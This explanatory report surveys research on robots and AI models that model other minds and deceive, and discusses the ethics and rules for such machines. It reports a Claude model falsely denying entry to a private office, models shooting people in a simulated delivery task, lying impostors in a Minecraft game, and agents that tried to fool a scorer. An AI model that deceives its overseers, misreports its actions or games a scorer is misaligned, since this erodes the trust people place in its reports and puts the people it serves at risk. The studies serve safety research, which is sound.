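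It is easier to tell that a signal was false than whether it was deliberate. Dragan and colleagues had 12 people play against the robot arm and try to take the bottle it was reaching for. After the arm misled them, seven thought it had done so intentionally. Of the other five, two thought a programmer had designed the movement by hand, and three thought the arm had to move that way. Trust in the robot fell across the group. A rival robot would face the same problem with Wagner and Arkin's hider, because the hider sometimes knocked over a marker by accident.

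Dragan and colleagues note that a robot can also use the calculations behind deceptive motion to measure how misleading its own movement is and avoid misleading anyone accidentally. An inspector with access to the robot's stored destination could run the same calculation on its recorded path to find the stretches that suggested a different destination.

### Does learning about minds lead to lying?

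Wagner and Arkin argue that their results link theory of mind to successful deception. But they designed the hider to use its model of the mark, so the experiments could only show how much the model helped. They could not show whether someone who learns to model other minds will start to deceive without being told to, which researchers have tested with children.

In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015) worked with 42 children of about three who had all told the truth ten times in a row in a hiding game. The child hid a candy under one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes were closed. The experimenter then asked where it was and chose whichever cup the child pointed to, so the child could keep the candy only by pointing to the empty one.

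The experiment included a course of six sessions, held every other day. Some children learned about minds, while the others learned about physical concepts. In the lessons about minds, for example, children saw that a pencil box held something other than pencils, then said what somebody who had not looked inside would expect to find. Afterwards, the children who had learned about minds lied significantly more, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* reports that the difference lasted over a 30-day period.

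This is good evidence that learning about minds can lead to lying, because the children were randomly assigned to their training and nobody taught them to lie. It doesn't show that children need such learning in order to lie. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children’s prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, point out that both groups lied increasingly often over six days of repeated testing, though the group trained on minds still lied more. The other children may have learned by trial and error that pointing to the empty cup wins candy, much as the Lausanne robots learned to keep their lights off near food.

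It is also unclear which part of theory of mind matters for deception. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 children three times, about four months apart. Children who understood early that people want different things, and that people know only what they have had access to, lied more later. The ability to hold back a response also predicted lying. Understanding false beliefs did not, even though a successful lie creates a false belief.

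The review *Deceptive behaviour in autism* describes a study in which six of 14 autistic adolescents and adults successfully deceived an opponent. Only two of those six could correctly predict where the opponent would look. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that a person can mislead an opponent without being able to say what the opponent will do.

A robot's ability to pass a false-belief test would therefore be a poor warning sign of deception. Wagner and Arkin's hider needed to know what the seeker wanted and what it could sense. Similar knowledge predicted lying in Zhao and colleagues' study. The hider assumed that the seeker would interpret the markers the same way it did, and never had to track an outdated belief.

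What a robot does with its understanding of others also depends on its goals. Gao and colleagues trained 9- and 10-year-olds to reason about misunderstandings, persuasion and bluffs, and found that the children became more likely to pretend to like a disappointing gift. The effect had faded six months later. *Theory of Mind and Concealing vs. Forthcoming Communication in Adolescence* cites evidence that young adolescents with better theory of mind tended to lie only occasionally, and more often for someone else's benefit. People have reasons not to lie that Wagner's robot lacked. In the card game, changing whose points a robot counted was enough to make it congratulate people on wrong guesses instead of denying their correct ones.

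## Do general-purpose AI models bring social understanding and deception to robots?

Wagner's card-playing robot lied only because its designer had given it a table of points in which a false statement scored best. A general-purpose model can lie without such a table because its developers train it on vast amounts of text and images, and much of the text describes people working out what others know, helping them, bluffing them or making up alibis. A robot controlled by such a model might blame the cat for a broken vase, even though nobody programmed it with facts about cats, vases or excuses.

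A general-purpose AI model has already learned how people mislead one another, but researchers still need to find out whether it can use this knowledge when it works through a robot's camera and motors. Developers also train these models to be honest and avoid harm, and that training may not carry over to a robot either.

### From camera image to movement

The model controls the robot in a loop. Software on the robot sends the model the latest camera image, written instructions and a list of the commands it may use. The model replies with a command, such as driving to the kitchen or picking up a cup. The robot carries it out and sends back a new image, and the loop repeats until the task ends. In *Ludi0.1* (2026), a system for robots that deal with people, the model receives four views from a 360-degree camera on the robot's head. It can send the robot only to named points on a stored map,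 and it handles objects through a ready-made pick-and-place command. The simulated version uses the same commands and instructions as the real robot, so researchers can test the model in thousands of virtual homes.

Designers can give the model more or less control over the robot. It may set the angle of every joint, specify where the hand should go, or write a short program for a series of movements. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found in earlier tests that models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had trained in advance.

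Newer models are much better at this. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave them a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised every task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, with 41. Astra made no mistakes at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart delivered by a conveyor. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and together the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

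The gap is smaller in the same firm's tests on physical robot arms, with scores of 79 for Astra, 78 for Sol and 75 for Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks general-purpose language models first and second among robot controllers, ahead of every system built specifically for robots. Playground offers such evaluations, so it has some interest in the field looking active, but it also reports that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

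This slowness limits how such robots can interact. *Robot-Use Agents* attributes the delay between commands to the model's thinking time and the internet connection. Two robots could still agree on which one uses a charging station, but they would need a faster controller to pass each other in a corridor.

None of the ten humanoid tasks involved another agent, so a model could score perfectly without any theory of mind.

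### Answering questions about minds, and acting on the answers

The first tests of theory of mind in language models used short written stories like the one about Maxi and the chocolate. Results improved quickly with each new generation of models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Hagendorff in which GPT-4 could carry out deception strategies, while an older version of GPT-3 failed even in simple scenarios. In a text game studied by O'Gara, killers controlled by GPT-4 got away with their crimes more often than those controlled by smaller models.

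Sceptics replied that the models might have memorised the stories' pattern. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman reported that models failed when he made trivial changes to the stories. If Maxi's drawer had a glass front, for example, he would see the chocolate as soon as he came in, but a model that had only learned how such stories usually end would still predict that he would look in the cupboard.

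Those models are now several generations old, and a newer objection applies however the stories are worded. Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, cite evidence that models that pass false-belief tests can still fail to use what they infer about others' beliefs when choosing what to do. Researchers dispute what passing proves about understanding, as they do for the observer on the ceiling at Columbia, but a robot's partners will mainly care whether it acts on what it has inferred.

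Several recent tests replace the stories with video, but the model only answers questions about what it watches. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* reports that leading models did worse than people on MoMentS, a test about the mental states of characters in short films. It also lists MuMA-ToM, which it calls the first test to combine several kinds of input with several embodied agents. *Video-Only ToM* (2026) uses first-person videos, which are closer to what a robot's own camera would record, with questions about people's goals, beliefs and next actions.

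Juneja and colleagues instead had models control two or more agents in a simulated household. Each agent was barred from certain rooms, had some private information and could send only a few messages. One agent might know which cabinet an object belonged on, while only its partner could reach that cabinet. A run succeeded if the objects ended up in the right state. Afterwards, the researchers asked each agent what another agent knew, such as what state the other agent thought the fridge was in. They excluded any task that the agents couldn't finish even when every agent had all the information, so that a general inability to do the task would not be mistaken for a lack of theory of mind.

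They tested seven models on a standard set of tasks and a hard set. The table shows the share of successful runs for the four models with complete results.

| Model | Standard: task completed | Standard: questions answered | Hard: task completed | Hard: questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
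| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

On the hard set, no model completed any single task in all three attempts. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often state what their partners know but can't reliably use that information.

The standard set doesn't support this conclusion. On that set, the four models completed an average of 28% of runs and answered the questions correctly in 27%, and both Gemini models were better at acting than at answering. The difference between the sets probably comes from how the researchers made the hard tasks. A coding agent wrote new tasks after seeing examples, and for the hard set, nine in ten examples were tasks that earlier models had failed to complete. This selects for tasks that are hard to carry out, but not for hard questions. The models answered more questions correctly on the hard set than on the standard one. The percentages are also consistent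 with a sample of only 40 tasks in each set.

Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failed runs and traced 37 of them to poor handling of who knew what. In one, an agent knew the right cabinet but named it only after its partners had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong one. In another, an agent opened the fridge and never told the agents who needed to know it was open to do their part of the task. A third agent kept asking a partner to do something in a room the partner could not enter. About a third of the tasks in the collection involved beliefs nested three deep, but nesting was not the main problem, because the models were unreliable at every depth.

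These mistakes are basic failures of perspective taking, and the models that made them could often answer correctly when asked. People make such mistakes too, particularly in large organisations. GPT-5.4 and its contemporaries are older than the models that lead the humanoid test, so current models may do better.

### A denied visit to a private office

Good behaviour in text may not carry over to robots either. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios. Each model faced the scenarios both as written hypotheticals and while controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in writing, but when they controlled the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved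 much less safely.

Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had gone in. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the experiments to bring out failures, and caution against expecting these rates in the real world.

The two results are different kinds of failure. A robot that hands a knife to a toddler may not have recognised the knife or the toddler. Better vision might fix that without changing what the model is trying to do. Fable 5.1 may also have entered the office by mistake, because it misread a door or a sign. But that mistake does not explain its later denial if the model had by then identified where it had been. Better vision could even make this problem worse, by giving the model more accurate information that it then denies.

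The phrase "knowing or suspecting" covers two cases, so the denials were not necessarily all lies. If the model knew it had been in the office and wanted its listener to believe otherwise, it was lying. If it only suspected this and answered with a flat no, it claimed more certainty than it had. That is misleading, and a building's owner would be right to object, but it is not quite a lie. So 62 is an upper limit on the number of lies in those 100 runs.

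A denial like this requires very little theory of mind. People in human writing often say they were never there, so a model could produce the phrase without tracking what its listener knows. Researchers could test for this by varying whether the listener saw the robot go in. If the model denied the visit just as often to witnesses as to everyone else, it would not be tracking the listener's knowledge. If it admitted the visit only to witnesses, it would be using perspective taking to decide when to lie, much as Wagner's robot learned to be honest with people in orange uniforms.

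The listener could also be another robot. Suppose a security robot asks a cleaning robot whether it has been in the office, and updates the building's records with the answer. The security robot can't look for signs of guilt in a face, and the answer may be the only information it has. Checking the answer against the cleaning robot's recorded route, which the language model should not be able to edit, would be safer.

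Other researchers have found a similar gap between text and robots. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) tested seven models on five unsafe tasks involving objects such as a doll, a burner and a toaster. It compared how often the models refused in text, in simulation and on a real two-armed robot, and found that refusal "does not survive robot control", in the words of its subtitle. In the text version, a user names the objects, so a model that goes ahead in the robot version may simply have missed the danger in the picture. To account for this, the researchers added a version in which the robot's instructions also listed the objects. The Anthropic scenarios need a similar control because it helps to separate a model that doesn't recognize the problem from one that recognizes it and carries on.

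How a robot behaves also depends heavily on which model controls it. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) put models in charge of a simulated delivery robot with several tools, including a gun. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking a warehouse entrance in 21 of 30 runs, then continued the delivery. In another scene, Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a worker in 20 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. These scenes did not test honesty, but the differences between models are large enough that Fable 5.1's denials are a poor guide to what other models would say about the office.

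### When the robots want different things

Few studies use general-purpose models to control several robots with conflicting interests, and the closest ones use simulated characters. Most work with several robots gives them a shared goal. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), each robot uses its own copy of a language model to decide which of them should take a target that both prefer, and neither receives the other's answer. In one example, robot 1 is 3 steps from the target and robot 2 is 4 steps away. The only other target is 5 steps from robot 1 and 8 from robot 2. Both copies choose robot 2 for the preferred target, although it is farther away, and the pair finishes in 5 steps, compared with 8 under a rule that always favours the lower-numbered robot.

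Identical reasoning helps here, unlike in a corridor, because both copies need to give the same name. If the two copies picked names at random, using probabilities that neither could gain by changing, the expected total would be 8.75 steps, including penalties for a clash and for leaving the target unclaimed, which is worse than following the fixed rule. Robots running models from different developers might lose this advantage, since the models could weigh the same distances differently.

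In *Sharing the Road*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) gave the models different aims and private information. One model bargained for all the automated cars on a road and another for all the human-driven ones, and they had to agree on how to divide the space. Models whose objectives included fairness reached agreement much more often, but the agreements did not always use the road well. The models only negotiated and did not drive any of the vehicles.

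Half of Juneja and colleagues' household tasks also gave agents private goals alongside the shared one, and the agents handled these clumsily. Some announced their private goal at once, so their partners could easily block or undo it. Others pursued it so eagerly that they damaged the shared task. Agents that reveal their plans this readily are poor deceivers, at least when nobody has told them they have opponents.

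The models did much better at misleading others in a game that requires deception. Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, built a three-dimensional version of the hidden-role game Among Us inside the video game Minecraft. Two of the eight players are impostors, who try to kill the six crewmates without being caught. The crewmates carry out small missions around the map. When someone reports a body or calls an emergency, the surviving players meet, talk and vote on whom to eject. The models move their characters by writing short programs, for example to approach a victim, attack and run for cover.

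Ahn and colleagues identified 23 kinds of behaviour that they count as deception in the records of 48 games. Some of these, such as waiting until no witness is around or running away after a kill, are concealment rather than deception as defined here. An impostor that stands at a mission site and pretends to work is sending a false signal without words. One that invents an alibi in the meeting, or claims to have seen another player commit the killing, is lying. For many of their actions, impostors also wrote a one-line note about the purpose, which no other player could see. These notes are some evidence of intent, and researchers could not have collected anything similar from the Lausanne robots with their blue lights.

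Models that won as impostors differed from those that lost more in what they did than in what they said. The biggest difference was in camouflage, such as faking missions or wandering about like an ordinary crewmate, which researchers would miss if they tested only a model's conversation. Models that were good impostors also tended to be good crewmates, so much the same abilities may help a model deceive, cooperate and catch deceivers.

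The game measures the ability to deceive, not the inclination, because its rules reward impostors for deceiving. In half of the versions that Ahn and colleagues compared, the impostors' instructions also included tactics with worked examples, while in the other half they got only the rules and their role. A warehouse robot has no such role, but it might have a target it can meet only by misreporting its work. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which studies a text version of the game, cites research in which trial-and-error training promoted deceptive signals even in cooperative games. The software agents in the July 2026 incident also tried to fool a scorer, though no one had given them the role of impostor.

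The impostors had a lot of help locating other players. When Ahn and colleagues gave them only a first-person view, they killed nobody in ten games. Each of the two models tested had otherwise won 40% of its games. With this limited view, GPT-4.1-mini won none and Qwen3.6-27B won 20%, and its only win came because time ran out. Crewmates also struggled with only a first-person view. In all later games, both sides therefore had a map of the whole area that kept every player's last known position, much as an overhead camera tracked the robots in earlier hide-and-seek experiments.

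Physical robots that rely on their own cameras would face the same difficulty, but a fleet that shares a live map would not. Both models are also small compared with those that now lead the humanoid test, where every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. A more direct experiment would need only two robots, each with its own camera and model, working for rival firms and sharing one charging station. Researchers could compare what each robot tells the other about its own battery with the reading it had just received.

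## What worries roboticists about machines that model minds?

Several roboticists who build machines that predict other agents have also warned about them, often when announcing their results. When Columbia University reported that its observer could predict a partner robot's route, Hod Lipson acknowledged that robots that can anticipate how people think might also learn to manipulate those thoughts. He told Evarts that robots "aren't going to remain passive instruction-following machines for long", and hoped that policymakers could help keep the technology in check.

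The observer could not manipulate anybody, because it only produced pictures. But Yale Scientific's *Robotic Theory of Mind* reports that Lipson and Boyuan Chen next wanted to study whether two robots that model each other would turn to manipulation and deception if they faced a challenge. Both see benefits and risks in the technology, according to the article, with the risks including loss of privacy, influence over human behaviour and unequal access.

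Chen was more hopeful than Lipson. He told Yale Scientific that AI is a tool that will improve people's lives and eventually become "just like electricity", so familiar that nobody notices it. This comparison is compatible with Lipson's appeal to policymakers, since electricity is heavily regulated. Chen also saw harm in robots that understand too little. At a hotel in China, a robot had brought him the wrong food and could not recognise its mistake.

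Columbia Engineering's *Creative Machines and the Future of Robotics* (2026) introduces a November podcast in which Lipson discusses creativity, how engineers might design things with AI, and why AI for the physical world is so hard to build. The introduction doesn't mention manipulation, but a short summary is poor evidence that he has stopped worrying about it.

Ronald Arkin and Alan Wagner had raised similar concerns in 2010, when they announced a robot that hid from another robot by leaving a false trail. In Georgia Tech's *Researchers Give Robots the Capability for Deceptive Behavior*, Arkin called for discussion of "what, if any, regulations or guidelines" should limit such systems. Wagner and Arkin (2009) had already noted that people may come to see a robot that deceives too often as unreliable or malicious, but that a robot that can't deceive may not survive a conflict.

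*Time* magazine listed the work among the top 50 inventions of 2010, while another commentator called it a "terrible, terrible mistake". Arkin recounts both reactions in Technology and Society's *Ethics of Robotic Deception* (2018), where he also complains that researchers still had no guidelines. He later co-chaired the committee that drafted recommendations on deception for an initiative of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. He and Wagner have continued to work on the question, and a March 2024 paper they wrote with Rogers and others compares what people and language models recommend that a robot do. The paper is listed in *Related Work*, a reading list on robot deception.

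### A helper with one line changed

Alan Winfield, whose robots simulated other agents to rescue them, tested the worry with Dieter Vanderelst, a colleague at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), they imagine a robot called Walter that helps its owner in a shell game against a swindler. Walter has X-ray vision, so it can see which cup hides the ball and point to it.

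They built a simple version of this game with two humanoid robots, each 60 centimetres tall. The red robot stood in for the person, and the blue one was the helper. Two spots on the floor served as buttons, one right and one wrong, and only the blue robot knew which was which. The red robot set off towards a button the researchers had chosen.

About once a second, the blue robot's software worked out where the red robot was going by comparing the red robot's direction of movement with the direction of each button. It then predicted what would happen if the blue robot did nothing, walked to either button, or pointed to either button. The software assumed that the red robot would always go where the blue one pointed.

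For each predicted outcome, the software gave each robot a value

*q* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(*d* − 0.25)</sup>)

where *d* is the robot's final distance from the wrong button. With distances in metres, a robot standing on the wrong button gets about 0.08, and one at least a metre away gets almost 1. The blue robot then chose the action with the best total score. Vanderelst and Winfield changed only the line of code that calculated this total.

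| Version of the blue robot | Total score | If the red robot headed for the right button | If the red robot headed for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | *q* of the red robot | Did not interfere | Pointed to the right button |
| Competitive | *q* of the blue robot | Went to the right button itself | Went to the right button itself |
| Aggressive | −*q* of the red robot | Pointed to the wrong button | Did nothing |

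This is the strongest experimental support for Lipson's worry, because all three versions used the same software to predict the red robot's behaviour. To help the red robot, the blue one had to predict where it was going and how it would respond to advice. With a minus sign in front of the score, the blue robot used the same predictions to lead the red one to the wrong button.

The competitive version is weaker evidence than the aggressive one because the blue robot already knew which button was right and could have walked there without predicting anything about the red robot. The aggressive robot needed its predictions to recognise when the red robot was about to succeed and to send a signal that would change the red robot's course. Vanderelst and Winfield note that neither the aggressive robot nor its maker gained anything from the pointing. It was a false signal, but it counts as deception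 in Bond and Robinson's sense only if a higher score in the robot's own program is a benefit.

The red robot was also as easy to deceive as possible, because its program made it follow every suggestion. A person who lost twice on Walter's advice would probably stop taking it. The researchers show three repetitions of each situation but give no success rate. An overhead tracking system supplied both robots' positions. These limitations don't affect the researchers' main point that they had to change very little of the program. But they made the change themselves, so the experiment shows that a person can easily turn a helper into an adversary, not that a helper will become one by itself.

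Vanderelst and Winfield argue that a robot that helps people well will need to understand their weaknesses, preferences and emotions, and that an unscrupulous manufacturer could use the same understanding to harm them. They conclude that, without governance backed by law, developing ethical robots will increase the risk of misuse. But their argument applies to many other robots too. A robot that predicts people's movements to avoid bumping into them could use the same predictions to block their way. If developers gave up on ethical robots, these machines would still exist, but without the part of the program that checks for harm.

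They considered a technical safeguard requiring a robot to verify its ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed. They thought this was feasible but unlikely to stop a determined designer or hacker. It might still stop an owner from tampering casually, which matters if tampering requires changing only one line.

In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine humanoids in care homes in 2036 that predict the outcomes of several possible actions and choose the safest. These robots would use much the same design as Winfield's, so somebody would have to control who can change the definition of "safest".

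### Deceiving for someone's own good

Arkin thinks it is debatable whether robots should ever deceive. A rescue robot might have to calm a panicking victim by making the situation sound better than it is, and a care robot might mislead a patient with dementia to keep them safe. In Technology and Society, he contrasts Kant's view that lying is fundamentally wrong with the view that such lies can be right because of their consequences. He leaves open whether good intentions are enough to justify giving a robot the ability to lie.

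Arkin is less hesitant about deception by military robots. In *Robots that Need to Mislead*, he sees a valuable role for deception in war and points out that the US Army has a field manual on it. He also describes two tactics that his group borrowed from animals and tested in simulation. In one, based on squirrels, a robot guarding several stores visited the empty ones when a rival was around, which delayed the rival's discovery of the full ones.

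The other tactic was based on birds that gather to drive off a predator. A weak bird may join them and feign strength. Bluffing worked best when the bluffers brought the group up to the minimum size needed to make the predator flee. In smaller groups, complete honesty led to the fewest deaths because the penalty for bluffing was high. When the researchers reduced the penalty, some bluffing could lower the death rate. A robot that calculates whether to deceive would presumably respond to penalties similarly, so rule-makers could use them to discourage deception, provided that somebody detects it.

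Arkin worries that such methods will spread beyond the military. Vanderelst and Winfield's result makes this more plausible, because software that models a rival can serve a new purpose after a small change. A warehouse robot could use the squirrel tactic to send a competitor's robot to empty shelves.

Some of Arkin's later work is about teams of robots that mislead other teams. *Misdirection in Robot Teams* describes how a few robots might imitate a larger force, or how accomplices might support a deception without sending the main false signal themselves. Using accomplices would make the deception harder to detect, since an inspector who examined each one separately might find nothing wrong. Arkin argues that designers must anticipate both intentional and unintentional misdirection as teams of robots make more critical decisions for themselves.

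Will Bridewell, a computer scientist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, and Alistair Isaac, who teaches about mind and cognition at the University of Edinburgh, make a more general case for robots that lie. They told Gizmodo in 2017 that people rely on small deceptions to get along, such as praising a colleague's haircut. Robots that work closely with people may need the same skill. Isaac adds that if a murderer asks where the intended victim is, a robot that can lie could send the murderer the wrong way, while an honest one could at best stay silent.

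Isaac also offers an unusual reading of HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL had orders to keep the mission's true purpose secret from the crew, and Isaac argues that it killed them because nobody had programmed it to lie. The example is fictional, but a real machine that must keep a secret and has no acceptable way to do so may also resort to a harmful one. Designers could avoid this without programming the machine to lie, by giving it fewer secrets or letting it say openly that it can't answer.

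According to Bridewell, to deceive well, a robot must be able to represent what others want and believe (including their false beliefs), standing norms such as "be truthful", and ulterior motives that can override those norms. A polite lie and a fraud can both use all three abilities, so the motive determines whether the deception is acceptable.

The examples assume that the robot judges the situation correctly. A robot that lies to suspected murderers will sometimes lie to a police officer looking for the same person. Like false trails, kind lies stop working once people expect them.

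Bridewell replies to a related worry that people are never forced to believe what they hear, and can weigh its source and context. Most adults choosing a used car can do that, but the people in Arkin's two main examples, a panicking victim and a patient with dementia, are among those least able to check what a robot tells them.

### Harm to vulnerable people

Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that a robot deceives somebody if it leads them to a false belief, even if nobody intended this or benefits from it. Their definition is therefore broader than Bond and Robinson's. One example is Paro, a furry robot seal that comforts older people. Its makers wanted it to remind people of a pet, but some users come to think it has feelings.

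Amanda and Noel Sharkey judge deception by its effects. They do not condemn all such illusions, and cite evidence that Paro can improve vulnerable people's well-being, but they expect two kinds of harm. The first comes from believing that a robot cares. A child might prefer a companion that always agrees, an old person might tell a robot private things that its maker passes on, and relatives might visit less often because the robot seems like enough company.

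The second kind of harm comes from overestimating what a robot understands. Somebody might leave a robot in charge of a child when the robot can't tell whether the child has picked up scissors to do a craft project or to poke them into a toaster. AI systems have become much better at interpreting scenes since 2021, but the incident in which the Claude model brought a simulated toddler a knife suggests that the worry is still current.

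The evidence for the first kind of harm is indirect, as Sharkey and Sharkey acknowledge, because it would be unethical to leave babies with robots as an experiment. They cite studies of children in Romanian orphanages and of young monkeys raised with artificial mothers. The studies show that a lack of care does great damage, but not that deception does. A robot that didn't look alive would be just as bad a substitute for a parent. Deception matters here mainly because it could make adults think the robot is a good enough substitute.

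Sharkey and Sharkey hold people responsible for what deceptive robots do. They object when Arkin says robots deceived an observer, because a programmer had written the behaviour by hand. They say the same of the Lausanne robots with blue lights, which nobody programmed to mislead, because people designed the arena and chose how to score the robots. They also think developers and sellers should answer for harmful deceptions they did not intend but should have foreseen.

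They want manufacturers to carry the burden of proof, as drug companies do. They would prohibit robots for babies, young children and vulnerable older people by default in sensitive uses such as care, until the maker had convincing evidence of a benefit. A simpler remedy would be to make the robot keep reminding people that it is a machine, but they think this might not prevent attachment and could spoil the comfort the robot gives.

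### Why hidden abilities may be the worst

The philosopher John Danaher agrees that robotic deception can be harmful, but disagrees about which kind matters most. In *Robot Betrayal*, he divides it by what the false signal is about. In external state deception, the robot misleads someone about the world, for example by telling a healthy patient to buy treatment. In superficial state deception, it suggests that it has an ability or feeling that it lacks. In hidden state deception, it uses a signal to conceal an ability that it has. Danaher's example is a robot that turns its eyes away while a concealed camera keeps recording. This is deception and not just concealment because the averted eyes falsely signal that nobody is watching.

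Danaher thinks the same ethical rules should apply to external state deception whether a person or a robot does it. He doesn't consider most superficial state deception to be deception. He argues that people can't look into one another's minds either, so consistent behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of what another feels. If a robot is consistently affectionate, then, its user is entitled to treat the affection as genuine. Sharkey and Sharkey reject this because they hold that present robots have no feelings to express.

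Danaher considers hidden abilities worse because they can amount to betrayal. Companies sell some robots as companions and carers. Shared experiences and signs of affection can create the kind of relationship people have with family and friends, which carries duties of loyalty. A robot that uses those signs to win trust while secretly recording for someone else violates those duties. Appeals to a greater good should therefore excuse its secret recording less easily than they would if the robot only served coffee.

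A critic who doubts that anyone can be friends with a robot will reject the word "betrayal" but can still object to the hidden camera, because the manufacturer has exploited the user's trust. Danaher also mentions another possible basis for special protection, the legal duty of loyalty that lawyers owe their clients, which does not depend on friendship.

Public opinion partly supports Danaher's ranking. A study of nearly 500 people, led by Andres Rosero of George Mason University, tested reactions to all three kinds of deception in medical, cleaning and retail work. According to AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie* (2024), people accepted lies that spared someone pain but not lies about the robot's own capabilities, including exaggerations, which Danaher mostly excuses. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* reports that they disapproved most of hidden state deception and tended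 to blame developers or owners for it. People saw the different kinds of deception in different settings, which may explain some of the difference in their reactions.

Hiding an ability may still be the most damaging way for one robot to deceive another, even though this sort of betrayal doesn't apply between robots, because it makes the deceived robot's predictions wrong in many situations. If a seeker with infrared had denied having it, for example, Wagner and Arkin's simulated hider would have misjudged which false clues would work on it. A single false trail would have misled the seeker about only one hiding place.

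Danaher also recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which Cyrano woos Roxane with letters that another man passes off as his own. In Vanderelst and Winfield's experiment, the blue robot's pointing looked the same whether it was helpful or aggressive, so the red robot could have found out whose interests the pointing served only by checking the result.

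### From prediction to manipulation

A robot that predicts others can manipulate them only if it also has an aim that conflicts with theirs, a way to influence them, and a reward for doing so successfully. The table compares robots from several experiments.

| Robot | Predicts the other agent | Conflicting aim | Channel | Reward for misleading or concealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia observer | Yes | No | None | No |
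| Helpful blue robot | Yes | No | Pointing | No |
| Aggressive blue robot | Yes | Yes | Pointing | Yes |
| Wagner and Arkin's hider | Yes | Yes | Fallen markers | Yes |
| Unrelated Lausanne robots, selected individually | No | Yes | Blue light | Yes |

The first two robots could predict others but had no reason to mislead them, so prediction is not enough for deception. Nor is it always necessary, since the Lausanne robots learned to conceal food without predicting anyone.

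Designers have the most control over a robot's aim when they write it into the program, but then anyone else who can edit the program can change it. Robots that run on general-purpose models may have no single line of code that sets their aim. An operator can change what they do with an ordinary written instruction, such as the one that made models play impostors in Minecraft. Training can also give them aims that nobody chose. No one told the software agents in the July 2026 incident to deceive their scorer.

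Aims can also conflict in robots meant to help. Nautilus' *How to Build a Trustworthy Robot*, an interview with the roboticist Sharmita Dey of ETH Zurich, gives the example of a Paro that learns that a patient called Sally accepts reminders only after her favourite song. Though most people would call this considerate, a robot rewarded for how often Sally complies will learn whatever makes her comply, whether or not it is good for her. If the company rewarded purchases instead, the robot could learn to play the song before an advertisement. Sharkey and Sharkey warn about this kind of selling and suggest a law against it.

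Designers largely decide what robots are rewarded for during training. When the Lausanne researchers selected whole colonies, for example, the robots signaled honestly. But a buyer may later set new targets, and designers don't control what rival companies reward their robots for.

The channel is the hardest of the three to remove. A designer can leave out a loudspeaker or a light, but observers can still interpret the movements of any robot they can see. Dragan and colleagues built a planner that misled people using only the path of an arm. Designers can still make false signals easier to catch, for example by recording what information the robot had when it sent them.

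Lipson's worry is therefore justified as a warning about what could happen. But policymakers would miss part of the problem if they limited only how well robots predict others. Such a limit would restrict robots that use prediction to avoid collisions or help a partner build a table, and it would not affect the Lausanne robots. Rules about aims, rewards and who may change them would more directly address what Vanderelst and Winfield altered in their robot.

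## Which rules apply to robots that deceive or collude?

Lawmakers and standards bodies have mostly written rules about machines that mislead people. Two hypothetical cases show how far those rules also cover machines that mislead each other or break rules together.

In one case, a care robot tells an 82-year-old woman that her daughter wants her to renew its paid service. The daughter never said this, but the robot's software has learned that the claim brings in renewals. In the other case, delivery robots from two firms share a hospital site with a single charging station. Each reports a nearly empty battery when it has plenty of charge, so that the other will give way. Later they learn to cooperate. Both take a short cut through a fire lane that the hospital has closed to robots, and each warns the other when the site's patrol robot is near.

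### Principles and voluntary standards

The fourth of the UK's principles of robotics, as reprinted in Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI*, is that robots "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users" and that their machine nature should be transparent. The principles came out of a 2010 workshop that Alan Winfield helped organise for the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. Its participants wrote them to govern people, not robots, according to Elektor's *Ethical Robots and Robot Ethics*. History of Information's *Ethical principles for Designers, Builders and Users of Robots* records that the council published them in 2011 with the Arts and Humanities Research Council.

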